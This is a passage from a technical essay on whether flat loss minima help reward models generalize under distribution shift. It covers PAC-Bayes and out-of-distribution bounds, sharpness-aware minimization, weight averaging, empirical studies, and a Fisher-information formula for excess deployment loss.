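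For a diagonal Hessian, the number of binary digits worth recording, summed over all weights, is ½ log₂ det H plus a constant. D-optimality maximizes this determinant, up to a factor for the number of labels, yet Hochreiter and Schmidhuber want it small. The two goals are compatible because a designer compares sets of labels, while Hochreiter and Schmidhuber compare weight settings for a single set. Extra labels increase the number of digits worth recording only because they determine the weights more precisely.

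The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that every minimum of the training error lies close to weights that would be likely given all the data, including examples the network never saw. The second is that those likely weights do not need to be specified with great precision. A longer version, *Flat Minima* (1997), puts the argument in Bayesian form, using a prior over the functions a network can compute instead of over its weights.

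The argument implies that if two reward models fit the same labels equally well, the flatter one should better predict new comparisons of the same kind. A shift in the data undermines the first assumption, because a short description of the labelled comparisons can describe others poorly. In the earlier four-response example, the weight on feature 1 takes almost no bits to describe, because nearly any value fits. A developer who chose the simplest value, zero, and had the right weight on feature 2 would score a₁ and a₄ equally, although a₄ is a full point better.

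### When the minimum moves

A second argument is that the test loss has its minimum at different weights from the training loss, because the two datasets contain different examples or come from different distributions. If the minimum is sharp, even a small shift in its position leaves the test loss at the trained weights well above its lowest value.

Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021), in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, turn this picture into a formula. Let s be the displacement from the training minimum to the nearest test minimum, and H the Hessian of the test loss at its own minimum. The slope there is zero, so the first term of the expansion that matters is quadratic:

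test loss at the training minimum ≈ lowest nearby test loss + ½ sᵀHs.

A displacement of 0.2 raises the loss by 0.2 if the curvature along it is 10, but by 0.02 if the curvature is 1. Training rarely stops exactly at the minimum, so Bradley and colleagues add the remaining distance to s. They also average over training runs. If the runs' endpoints have covariance Σ, their spread adds a further ½ tr(ΣH) to the average test loss.

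The derivation assumes that each training minimum has a test minimum nearby and that the loss is close to quadratic between them. Bradley and colleagues at first also require strict minima, where the loss rises in every direction, but they later extend the result to networks with more parameters than data. One advantage of the formula is that it doesn't depend on the units of the weights. A change of units that doubles the displacement s also divides the curvature H by four, so ½ sᵀHs stays the same.

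Only the curvature along s matters, but a developer does not know s during training, so Bradley and colleagues conclude that reducing curvature in every direction helps. The prediction for a reward model is that a given displacement raises the loss on deployment comparisons less when that loss is flatter.

This is hard to use for choosing a training method, for two reasons. First, H is the curvature of the test loss, which can be very different from that of the training loss. In the four-response example, the training curvature along feature 1 is about 0.0002. If people in deployment compared only a₂ with a₃, the curvature along that feature would be 0.197, about a thousand times higher. A typical error of 2.3 in the weight would then raise the test loss by about 0.5, even though the training loss is almost flat in that direction.

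Second, the argument treats s as given. The training data determine where the training minimum lies, and the earlier approximation θ̂ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹g implies that the same label noise moves that minimum further when the training curvature is low. A method that flattens the training loss may therefore also lengthen s.

The formula also measures the loss on comparisons, not the error in the reward. Suppose a reward model overstates a gap by 2 points. If the true gap is 0, the expected loss rises by 0.43. If the true gap is 4, the loss rises by only 0.02, because the winner is already nearly certain. But a policy trained with τ = 1 overproduces the favoured response by the same factor, 7.4, in both cases. The deployment loss can therefore be flat even when reward errors matter for policy training.

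### Noise in the weights and a guarantee

PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", gives a bound that involves flatness. It applies to a network with random weights. Before seeing the data, one chooses a prior distribution P over the weights. After training, one chooses a second distribution Q, for example normal noise with standard deviation σ around the trained weights w. In the version that Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) use in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples:

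E_Q[loss on new data] ≤ E_Q[training loss] + √((KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))).

Near a minimum, the noise raises the average training loss by about ½σ² tr H, so a flat minimum allows more noise for the same increase in loss. More noise makes the complexity term under the square root smaller. If P has the same noise level around the starting weights w₀, then KL(Q ‖ P) = |w − w₀|²/(2σ²), which shrinks as σ grows.

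Suppose training moved the weights a distance of 10, with about 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

| Noise per weight, σ | KL(Q ‖ P) | Complexity term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 500,000 | 1.6 |

The loss in this bound lies between 0 and 1, so the last row guarantees nothing. If a network works only with noise of 0.01 or less, its minimum is too sharp for the theory to give a useful bound.

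*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) notes that the bound holds for any prior, any noise distribution and any way of finding w. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) argue that flatness alone does not ensure good generalization, and that sharpness has to be balanced against the size of the weights.

Suppose a linear reward model ranks every training pair correctly, each with a gap of 2. Doubling the weights changes no rankings, but it raises the gaps to 4 and cuts the curvature weight s(1 − s) from 0.105 to 0.018. By curvature alone, the second model is about six times better. But the PAC-Bayes bound also depends on the size of the weights. With a prior centred on zero, doubling the weights quadruples KL(Q ‖ P) at the same noise level.

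Developers deploy the trained network without the noise, so Foret and colleagues assume that adding noise would not lower the expected loss on new data. They then replace the average over noise with the worst training loss within a distance ρ of w. Their bound becomes trivial if |w|² exceeds ρ²(exp(4n/k) − 1), where k is the number of parameters. For a reward model with 7 billion parameters and 100,000 comparisons, ρ would have to be more than 130 times the length of the weight vector to avoid this. In practice, they suggest ρ = 0.05. The theorem motivates their training method but gives no useful guarantee for a network of this size.

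For reward models, the bound also requires a loss with an upper limit. The Bradley–Terry loss has none, so one would have to cap it or count wrongly ranked pairs instead. The training comparisons must also be independent draws from the distribution on which the model will be judged. Active selection breaks this condition by choosing pairs based on earlier labels, and so does any shift in deployment. The bound therefore supports choosing a flat reward model, with weights close to where they started, for new comparisons from the same source, but it does not cover shifted data.

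### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret and colleagues designed sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to look for flat regions during training. It seeks weights whose worst nearby loss is low:

minimize over w the maximum of L(w + u) over all |u| ≤ ρ,

usually with a standard penalty on large weights. Finding the exact maximum at every update would be expensive, so SAM approximates it with a single step uphill. Each update has four parts:

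1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch of examples at the current weights w.
2. Take the ascent step u = ρg/|g|, which moves a distance ρ in the direction where the loss rises fastest.
3. Compute the gradient again at w + u.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary descent step using the second gradient.

SAM therefore needs two gradients per update, about twice the usual computation. An exact derivative would also account for how u changes with w, but Foret and colleagues leave this out to save time. When they included it in one experiment, the network did worse on test data, and they could not explain why.

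To first order, the loss after the ascent step is L(w) + ρ|g|, so SAM penalizes steep slopes near the current weights. The second gradient is approximately g + ρHg/|g|, which gives extra weight to directions of high curvature. For example, let the loss be ½(10w₁² + w₂²), the current weights (1, 1) and ρ = 0.1. The first gradient is (10, 1) and the second is about (11.0, 1.01), so SAM lengthens the step by 10% along the steep direction and by 1% along the flat one. Close to a minimum, g shrinks but the ascent step keeps its length, which makes it hard for training to settle in a sharp minimum. In an image classifier that Foret and colleagues examined, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM.

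In practice SAM computes u separately for each batch or smaller group of examples. In the extreme case of one comparison at a time, with a linear reward, the worst weight change of length ρ lowers the winner's lead by exactly ρ|z|, where z is the feature difference. SAM then trains on −log σ(lead − ρ|z|), so pairs whose features differ more need a larger lead to reach the same loss.

This has a side effect when annotators disagree. Suppose they split 80 to 20 on a pair and ρ|z| = 0.5. Ordinary training predicts an 80% preference. SAM in this extreme form predicts 85%, which lowers s(1 − s) by a fifth. The minimum is flatter only because the reward model exaggerates the preference. With larger batches, the ascent step follows an average over many comparisons, so the effect should be weaker.

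Sharpness-aware minimization often needs to be adapted for large models. Developers commonly fine-tune these models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix and trains two small matrices whose product is added to it. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *EFlat-LoRA*, point out that separate ascent steps in the two small matrices interfere with each other and may miss the change to the full matrix that raises the loss most. They estimate that change and reproduce it by altering only one of the small matrices. To avoid computing a second gradient per update, they reuse a moving average of earlier ascent steps.

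*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies SAM to preference data to address a problem unrelated to shifted minima. Direct Preference Optimization lowers the probability of rejected responses, which can unintentionally lower the probability of preferred ones too. In the paper's simplified model, where only a linear output layer learns, the updates for rejected responses increase the prediction error fastest along high-curvature directions. SAM adds a correction proportional to the square of the curvature, but for rejected responses the usual ascent step makes the problem worse, and only a step in the opposite direction helps. Luo and colleagues perturb only the output layer, which adds almost no computation, and report better results on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Their result concerns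 how a policy learns from comparisons, so it is not evidence that a separately trained reward model would transfer better.

### Averaging weights along the way

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) also tends to end in flat regions, but it never measures sharpness. Training proceeds as usual for about three quarters of the planned run. After that, the developer keeps a running average of the weights, typically adding one new set after each pass through the data. If the average already includes l sets, the update is

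θ_avg ← (l · θ_avg + θ_new) / (l + 1).

*When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (Kaddour, Silva and colleagues, 2022) explains why stochastic weight averaging (SWA) should work. Gradient descent on small batches keeps moving around a region of good weights but rarely reaches its centre. Averaging the weights it visits moves the solution towards the centre. Gradients are also smaller in flat parts of the region, so training spends more of its updates there, and more of the averaged weights come from those parts. SWA needs no extra gradient computations.

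Kaddour and colleagues compared SWA and SAM on an image task and a task of summarizing computer code. SWA stayed in the same valley as ordinary training, while SAM reached a different one. SAM's solutions had a lower top eigenvalue but could still lie close to a side where the loss rose sharply. Averaging the weights along a SAM run gave the flattest solutions. On the image task, the top eigenvalue after ordinary training was about 5.75 times as high as it was with this averaging.

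Kaddour and colleagues cite earlier arguments that averaging a model's weights may improve generalization whatever the shape of the loss. So when averaging helps a model, including a reward model, flatness is not necessarily the reason.

### A bound for shifted data

None of the guarantees so far covers a change of distribution. Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, prove one that does. They divide the space of possible examples into K cells and ask two questions about them. How much can the loss differ between two examples in the same cell? And how differently do the training and deployment data spread over the cells? If the loss never exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

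deployment loss ≤ training loss + M·d + 2ε + 3M√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n).

Here ε is the largest difference in loss within a cell. The distance d is the sum, over all cells, of the absolute difference between a cell's share of the training examples and its share of the deployment examples. It ranges from 0, when the shares match in every cell, to 2, when no cell contains examples from both datasets.

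A second theorem bounds ε in terms of sharpness, which Zou and colleagues define as κ = |w|² tr H, the squared length of the weights times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. They show that ε is at most a multiple of κ plus a remainder, so a flatter solution has a smaller upper bound on its deployment loss.

The second theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer of random, frozen weights, where training adjusts only the output weights under a convex loss. It also assumes that, within each cell, the loss varies smoothly with the input and the training example with the highest loss lies near a point where the loss is lowest. A reward model with a trained last layer on frozen features has a similar structure, but its features are pretrained rather than random. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the link between ε and sharpness "is not exact" and that a theorem with fewer assumptions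 is still needed for general networks.

The bound is also very loose. In one of the paper's experiments, K is 1,000 and n is 500. With δ = 0.05, the last term alone is about 5M, five times the highest possible loss. With the same number of cells, it would take about 12,500 examples to reduce that term to M and about 1.25 million to reduce it to 0.1M. Language is so varied that a useful division of prompts and responses would probably need far more than 1,000 cells. Coarser cells would reduce K, but the loss would vary more within each cell. Because this is an upper bound, it does not show that a sharp solution does worse.

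Still, its form shows which shifts flatness could help with. Sharpness affects only ε, the variation within cells. If users slightly reword familiar requests, most new comparisons stay in cells that contain training data, and the bound is lower for a flat reward model than for a sharp one. If users write in a new language, the comparisons may land in cells with no training data. Then d approaches 2, and the bound exceeds M no matter how flat the minimum is.

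Zou and colleagues' own example of ridge regression complicates the advice to reduce curvature. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty β on large weights. Suppose there is one weight, the data contribute a curvature of 1, and the best weight without a penalty is 1. With the penalty, the fitted weight is 1/(1 + β) and the curvature is 1 + β, so κ = 1/(1 + β). Raising β from 0 to 1 doubles the curvature but halves κ, because the weight shrinks. Zou and colleagues describe the penalized solution as flatter. A developer who took "flatter" to mean "lower Hessian" would remove the penalty, even though larger penalties reduced the loss on shifted data in their simulation.

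## What tests of sharpness and generalization have found

Keskar and colleagues found that networks trained on large batches of examples ended at sharper minima and did worse on test data than networks trained on small batches. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang and colleagues, 2020) compared a large set of image classifiers trained with different settings and found that measures of sharpness predicted generalization better than the other measures tested. Dziugaite and colleagues warned in 2020 that this method could hide cases where a measure failed. Most of this early evidence also came from small image datasets.

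### Rescaling the weights

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that sharpness can change even when a network's outputs do not. Its example works for any network with two layers of weights and, between them, ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 makes the hidden units' outputs ten times larger, and dividing the second layer's weights by 10 cancels the change.

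The smallest such network has one hidden unit and outputs v · max(0, ux). Suppose the only training example has input x = 1 and target 1, and the loss is ½(output − 1)². Any positive u and v whose product is 1 fit it perfectly, and the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is then u² + v². This eigenvalue is 2 if both weights are 1 and 100.01 if u is 10 and v is 0.1, although the two networks give the same output for every x.

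Transformers allow similar changes, as Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. For example, multiplying the attention query weights by 10 and dividing the key weights by 10 leaves the attention scores unchanged. Two reward models could therefore score every response identically and still differ greatly in sharpness.

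One answer is adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021. It changes each weight in proportion to that weight's size and measures how much the loss rises. Near a minimum, this amounts to multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two weights it belongs to. In the example above, the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian is 2 for both networks.

The argument from experimental design avoids this problem because the variance of a predicted reward gap, vᵀM⁻¹v, does not depend on the units of the weights. The formula for a shifted minimum does not depend on them either.

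### Larger networks and shifted data

Andriushchenko and colleagues used adaptive sharpness to test whether flatter models generalize better, so this kind of rescaling cannot explain their results. They computed the rank correlation between sharpness and test error, which is 1 if sharper models always have more errors, −1 if they always have fewer, and near 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

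They first examined 56 vision transformers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with different amounts of regularization. The models' error rates ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, but lower sharpness did not go with lower error. When the sharpness measure was corrected for differences in the scale of the outputs, it had little relationship to error. Without that correction, the flattest models tended to have the most errors. This was true on ordinary test photographs and on shifted data, such as sketches and artistic renditions of the same objects.

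The next test is closer to how developers train reward models because it starts from a pretrained network. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, with 71 versions of it fine-tuned on ImageNet using different settings. Sharpness did not predict which versions did best on ordinary test images, and the flatter versions did consistently worse on images that differed systematically from the training images.

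The learning rate probably explains both the flatness and the errors, so sharpness itself may not have helped. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate, which means taking larger steps, tends to end at flatter minima. It also changes more of what the network learned in pretraining, and CLIP's original features handled the shifted images well.

A third test kept the learning rate fixed and compared 50 copies of BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. All did about equally well on ordinary test sentences. On sentences written to expose shortcuts, their accuracy varied widely, from 5% to 55% on one type. Yet the correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04.

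This result matters for reward models because all the copies fitted the same data about equally well and differed mainly on unusual inputs. These differences probably lie along directions that the data only weakly determine. Worst-case sharpness depends mostly on the highest eigenvalues, so measuring it probably would not reveal them.

To find out why earlier studies had been more favourable, Andriushchenko and colleagues returned to CIFAR-10, a small image dataset. They trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers, kept those with at most 1% training error, and tried 12 definitions of sharpness. Among convolutional networks trained with the same data augmentation, flatter ones had fewer errors. When they pooled all the convolutional networks, the correlation between sharpness and error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the measure. For the transformers, one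 version gave −0.68. Sharpness was closely related to the learning rate, so it predicted generalization only where a higher learning rate helped.

They also doubt that any single definition of sharpness could work for all data. In a simple linear model where each weight is the product of two parameters, one form of average sharpness equals the sum of the sizes of the weights, and the corresponding worst-case sharpness equals the size of the largest weight. A small sum is a sign of good generalization if only a few features matter, while a small maximum is a sign of it if many features matter about equally. A developer would therefore have to know something about people's preferences before choosing how to measure sharpness.

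### A flat minimum that memorizes

These correlations don't rule out the weaker claim that the flattest solutions always generalize, even if some sharp ones do too. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) tested this claim in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. In their task, each input is a list of 30 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. Each network is trained on 100 examples, which it can fit either by learning the rule or by memorizing them. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and measured sharpness as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

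| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Did SAM's solution generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| Without bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| With bias terms | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalization | Yes, given suitable training data | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

A bias term is a constant added to a hidden unit's input. It lets the network give each training example its own hidden unit, which responds only to that example. Such a network fits all 100 examples and outputs zero for the other billion or so possible inputs. Wen and colleagues prove that no network of this type can fit the examples and be flatter.

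Their proof shows why flatness cannot rule out memorization here. With squared error and a perfect fit, the sum of the eigenvalues is

tr H = (2/n) Σ |∇f(xᵢ)|²,

where f(xᵢ) is the network's output on training example i and the gradient is with respect to the weights. Only the training inputs appear in this formula. A network with just four active hidden units can compute the correct rule on every input, and it reaches exactly the same minimum value as the memorizing one. When Wen and colleagues trained the network with bias terms, SAM found a much flatter solution than ordinary gradient descent with a penalty on large weights, but it did much worse on new inputs.

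They report the same results for logistic loss if the training targets fall slightly short of certainty, which brings the example closer to the Bradley–Terry loss. A reward model that memorized its comparisons in this way would score almost all new responses equally, and the flatness of its training loss would not reveal the problem.

The network with layer normalization also has memorizing solutions that are as flat as possible, but SAM found a solution that generalizes almost perfectly. Something other than low sharpness must have led SAM to it. So an improvement from SAM does not by itself show that flatness was the cause.

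### Methods that aim for flat minima

These methods often help, whatever the cause. Kaddour and colleagues compared SAM and stochastic weight averaging (SWA) with ordinary training on 42 tasks. They reported that performance fell by at most 0.30 points and rose by at most 2.60. SAM did best on 7 of 10 language tasks but beat ordinary training on only 4 of 12 graph tasks.

On the image task with curvature measurements, the flatter minima also had higher accuracy. On the code-summarizing task, SWA left the largest eigenvalue almost unchanged, at 16.8 against 16.7 for ordinary training, while SAM lowered it to 11.3. Yet SWA improved the score by 0.83 points and SAM by only 0.57. On a task of predicting protein functions, neither method clearly helped. The weights with the lowest training loss on that task were far from those with the lowest test loss, contrary to the idea that the minimum shifts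 only slightly between training and test loss.

Deng and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million parameters, on eight language-understanding tasks. The average score was 89.4 with their version of SAM for low-rank adaptation, compared with 88.4 with ordinary low-rank adaptation. They attribute the gain to flatter minima, but other effects of SAM could also have raised the scores.

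The clearest recent evidence for flatness comes from a different problem, the damage that fine-tuning can do to a language model's existing abilities. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models with SAM or with AdamW, a standard optimizer, then fine-tuned them and measured forgetting as the rise in pretraining loss. When two 60-million-parameter models had learned to write code equally well, the pretraining loss had risen by about 0.1 for the one pretrained with SAM and by 0.5 for the one pretrained with AdamW.

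The SAM models were no better before fine-tuning, and some were slightly worse. They still forgot less when Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss. Further pretraining with SAM also helped an existing model with a billion parameters, which lost 31% less of its benchmark performance when fine-tuned on mathematics and 40% less when compressed to 4 bits per weight.

Their explanation uses the same approximation as the argument about shifted minima. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, the pretraining loss rises by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the Hessian of that loss. This setting favours flatness, because the weights move and Watts and colleagues test the model on the kind of data it was pretrained on, but after a reward model is deployed, its weights stay fixed and the data change.

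Reward models usually start as pretrained language models, and starting in a flat region of the pretraining loss might preserve useful features while the model learns from comparisons. Flatness in the reward model's own loss could also help if the developer later compresses the model or fine-tunes it for another purpose.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) also links forgetting to sharpness. Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and the paper finds that this makes the model sharper and more prone to forget. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with AI assistants. At the same training loss, models fine-tuned at a higher learning rate had lost more of their general abilities.

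Together with the CLIP results, this suggests that the best learning rate depends on the stage of training. A high rate in pretraining leads to a flatter model that forgets less, while in fine-tuning it may also lead to a flatter minimum but overwrites more of what the model knew. Rofin and colleagues also cite two studies, by Li and colleagues (2024) and Yano and colleagues (2026), in which sharper language models did worse after fine-tuning, both on data like the fine-tuning data and on other data.

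Other recent results are harder to interpret. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) reports that new transformer designs with flatter minima were better at predicting text from unfamiliar sources. Their average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was as low as 44.1, compared with 48.2 for a standard transformer. But the networks had different architectures, so flatness may not explain the improvement. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports benefits from SAM in reinforcement learning for language models, but it applies SAM to the policy objective, not to a reward model's loss.

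### Better models at sharper minima

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found the opposite of what the flat-minima argument predicts in most of the experiments in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*. They trained image classifiers with and without common forms of regularization, ten times each, using the same ten sets of starting weights and the same order of examples. These are their averages for one network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10:

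| Training method | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on corrupted images | Sharpness (Fisher–Rao norm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 72.0% | 0.186 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Penalty on large weights | 72.1% | 0.174 | 58.6% | 0.07 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.108 | 66.3% | 0.11 |
| Data augmentation | 88.6% | 0.077 | 68.8% | 3.94 |
| Data augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 0.014 | 71.4% | 5.57 |

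Calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Data augmentation here means training on rotated and cropped copies of the images. Two of the study's measures, the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, are designed to be unaffected by rescaling between layers, and they rank these five methods in the same order.

Sharpness and accuracy did not always rise together. On a harder image dataset, SAM raised the accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-18 from 50.3% to 53.7% while slightly lowering its Fisher–Rao norm. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, SAM increased sharpness and slightly reduced accuracy. Raising the radius of SAM's ascent step from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the Fisher–Rao norm further but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.5% to 62.9%. In a small language experiment, where a GPT-2 network predicted a person's country from their name, augmentation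 with SAM increased sharpness and greatly reduced calibration error, but accuracy stayed about the same.

Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that sharpness reflects how complicated a function the network has learned. They trained small networks to separate points on an inner circle from points on an outer one. Networks trained on circles that were closer together were sharper, but all of them classified every training and test point correctly. So a sharp minimum is not necessarily a sign of memorization.

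Their data also point to confidence as an explanation. The unregularized ResNet classified essentially all its training images correctly, with an average loss of about 0.0001, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.99% for the correct answer. The loss is almost flat at such probabilities. The network trained with augmentation and SAM got about 2% of the training images wrong, so it was probably less confident. The penalty on large weights, which tends to limit confidence, doubled the Fisher–Rao norm without changing accuracy.

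Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They trained the same network on randomly chosen labels, which it memorized, and then measured its sharpness using the correct labels. It scored 47 on relative flatness, where a higher score means a sharper minimum. The network trained on correct labels scored 34, and the best network in the table scored 4,971. By this measure, a network that had learned nothing useful was about a hundred times flatter than the best one. Relative flatness uses the curvature in the last layer. As with a linear reward, that curvature depends on the predicted probabilities but not on the labels, so confident predictions can make a network look equally flat whether they are right or wrong.

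### When an exaggerated reward looks flat

A reward model's confidence is the size of the gaps between its rewards. This table uses a linear reward with a single weight and one comparison between two responses that are equally likely under the starting policy. Each row doubles the reward in the row above, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

| Reward gap | Curvature weight s(1 − s) | Adaptive curvature, gap² · s(1 − s) | Odds of the higher-scored response under the best policy at τ = 1 |
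|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.420 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.283 | 55 to 1 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.021 | 2,981 to 1 |

Doubling a reward gap of 2 makes the loss about six times flatter and makes the policy respond more strongly to the reward. Because the best policy depends on the reward only through r/τ, doubling the reward at a fixed KL coefficient τ has the same effect as halving τ. In this example, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point rises from 0.33 to 0.60. The reward model's errors also double, so if it overrated a response by one point before, it now overrates it by two.

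These figures come from the Bradley–Terry and policy formulas, not from experiments, and they depend on the developer keeping τ fixed. If the developer instead trains the policy until it reaches a chosen KL divergence, doubling the reward does not change the best policy, because the same policy still earns the most reward at that divergence.

Training can increase the reward's scale even if no one intends it. If a reward model already ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all the reward gaps lowers the loss, from 0.127 to 0.018 for a pair with a gap of 2. Longer training can therefore make the minimum look flatter by exaggerating the reward. Disagreement among annotators limits this. If 88% of them prefer the same response, a gap of 2 is correct, and doubling it raises the average loss from 0.37 to 0.49. But when each pair has only one label, a large network may be able to fit them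 all, and the exaggeration then shows up only on held-out comparisons.

Diego Granziol made a similar argument about classifiers in *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020). Under cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, solutions with large weights and low loss should have a small Hessian. A penalty on large weights should therefore produce sharper minima even when it improves generalization. The argument also applies to reward models, because the Bradley–Terry loss is cross-entropy with two outcomes.

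Adaptive sharpness does not solve this problem. In the table, it rises at first, then falls by a third between a gap of 2 and a gap of 4, and is close to zero by a gap of 8. Andriushchenko and colleagues likewise found that for a linear classifier with no training errors, adaptive sharpness keeps falling as the weights grow. For ImageNet models, they applied a correction that Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed in 2020, which divides a classifier's outputs for each image by their standard deviation across the classes.

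This correction needs a small change for reward models because they have only one output. Before comparing the sharpness of two reward models, a developer could divide each model's rewards by their standard deviation over a fixed set of responses. This would also make it fairer to compare policies trained against the two models with the same τ.

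## Why training curvature helps and deployment curvature hurts

Most of these tests compared the curvature of the training loss with errors on other data. The loss on that other data, the deployment loss, has its own curvature, and a single formula includes both curvatures, with opposite effects. High training curvature reduces the error in the parameters, as in experimental design, while high deployment curvature increases the loss caused by the remaining error, as in the shifted-minimum argument.

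### Deriving the error formula

Let S be the training distribution and T the deployment distribution, and let H_S and H_T be the Hessians of the expected loss on each. Suppose for now that the same parameters θ* minimize both losses. This is true if θ* reproduces people's choice probabilities exactly and the shift from training to deployment is a covariate shift, meaning that the mix of response pairs changes but people judge any given pair the same way.

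The derivation takes four steps:

1. As in the argument for experimental design, the fitted parameters miss θ* by Δ ≈ −H_S⁻¹g, where g is the slope of the training loss at θ*.
2. The slope is an average of n independent gradients, so its covariance is C_S/n, where C_S is the gradient covariance. The covariance of Δ is therefore H_S⁻¹C_S H_S⁻¹/n.
3. The deployment loss has zero slope at θ*, so the error Δ raises it by about ½ΔᵀH_TΔ.
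4. The average of ΔᵀH_TΔ over possible sets of labels is the trace of H_T times the covariance of Δ.

The result is

expected excess loss ≈ ½ tr(H_T H_S⁻¹ C_S H_S⁻¹) / n,

where the excess loss is the amount by which the deployment loss exceeds its lowest possible value.

If the model is correct, C_S and H_S both equal the Fisher information I_S, and the formula shortens to

expected excess loss ≈ tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / (2n).

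With a single parameter, this is I_T/(2n·I_S), the deployment curvature divided by the training curvature and by twice the number of labels. With many parameters, it is a weighted form of V-optimality that averages the variance of the predicted reward gap over the deployment comparisons, giving more weight to close ones.

Without a shift, I_T equals I_S, so I_S⁻¹I_T is the identity matrix and the expected excess loss is d/(2n) for d parameters and n labels. The curvature cancels because a sharper minimum determines the parameters more precisely but makes each error raise the loss more, in the same proportion. For a linear reward with 4,096 weights and 100,000 labels, the expected excess loss is about 0.02 whether the minimum is sharp or flat. This may partly explain why sharpness predicted so little in the tests on ordinary data.

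### A shift towards a weak direction

Suppose a reward model has two parameters and is trained on 10,000 labels. The training curvature is I_S = diag(0.2, 0.002), so the labels determine the first parameter much more precisely than the second. The deployment curvature is I_T = diag(0.05, 0.1). The trace of I_T I_S⁻¹ is 0.05/0.2 + 0.1/0.002 = 50.25, and dividing by 20,000, twice the number of labels, gives an excess loss of about 0.0025. The table shows how this loss depends on the training curvature.

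| Case | Training eigenvalues | Trace of the training Hessian | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.2 and 0.002 | 0.202 | 0.0001 |
| Shift | 0.2 and 0.002 | 0.202 | 0.0025 |
| Shift, small eigenvalue doubled | 0.2 and 0.004 | 0.204 | 0.0013 |
| Shift, large eigenvalue doubled | 0.4 and 0.002 | 0.402 | 0.0025 |
| Shift, both eigenvalues halved | 0.1 and 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.0050 |

The shift multiplies the excess loss by 25, even though the deployment loss is flatter than the training loss by both its trace and its largest eigenvalue. This happens because the deployment loss curves in a direction where the training loss is nearly flat. Doubling the small training eigenvalue nearly halves the excess deployment loss but barely changes the trace, so a developer who tracked only the trace or the largest eigenvalue would miss this improvement. Doubling the large training eigenvalue nearly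 doubles the trace but hardly reduces the excess deployment loss.

It can also require few new labels. The 10,000 labels contain 20 units of information about the weak parameter. An evenly matched pair whose responses differ by 1 in that direction adds 0.25 units, so 80 such labels double the total. Another 10,000 labels of the original kind would reduce the excess loss by about as much as these 80.

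For a linear reward, searching for flat minima cannot achieve this, because the comparisons chosen and the true choice probabilities determine both matrices. For a neural network, a different minimum can have different gradients, and so different curvature in training and deployment. If all the gradients shrink by the same factor, the two matrices shrink together and the excess loss stays the same. A flatter minimum helps only if it lowers deployment curvature by a larger factor than training curvature in the directions that dominate the sum. Sharpness measured on training data alone is not enough to tell whether this has happened.

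### Bounds for finite samples

The derivation is only an approximation for large n. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a version for finite samples. If the model is correct and n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the excess loss of the ordinary fit is at most

c · tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) · log(d/δ) / n

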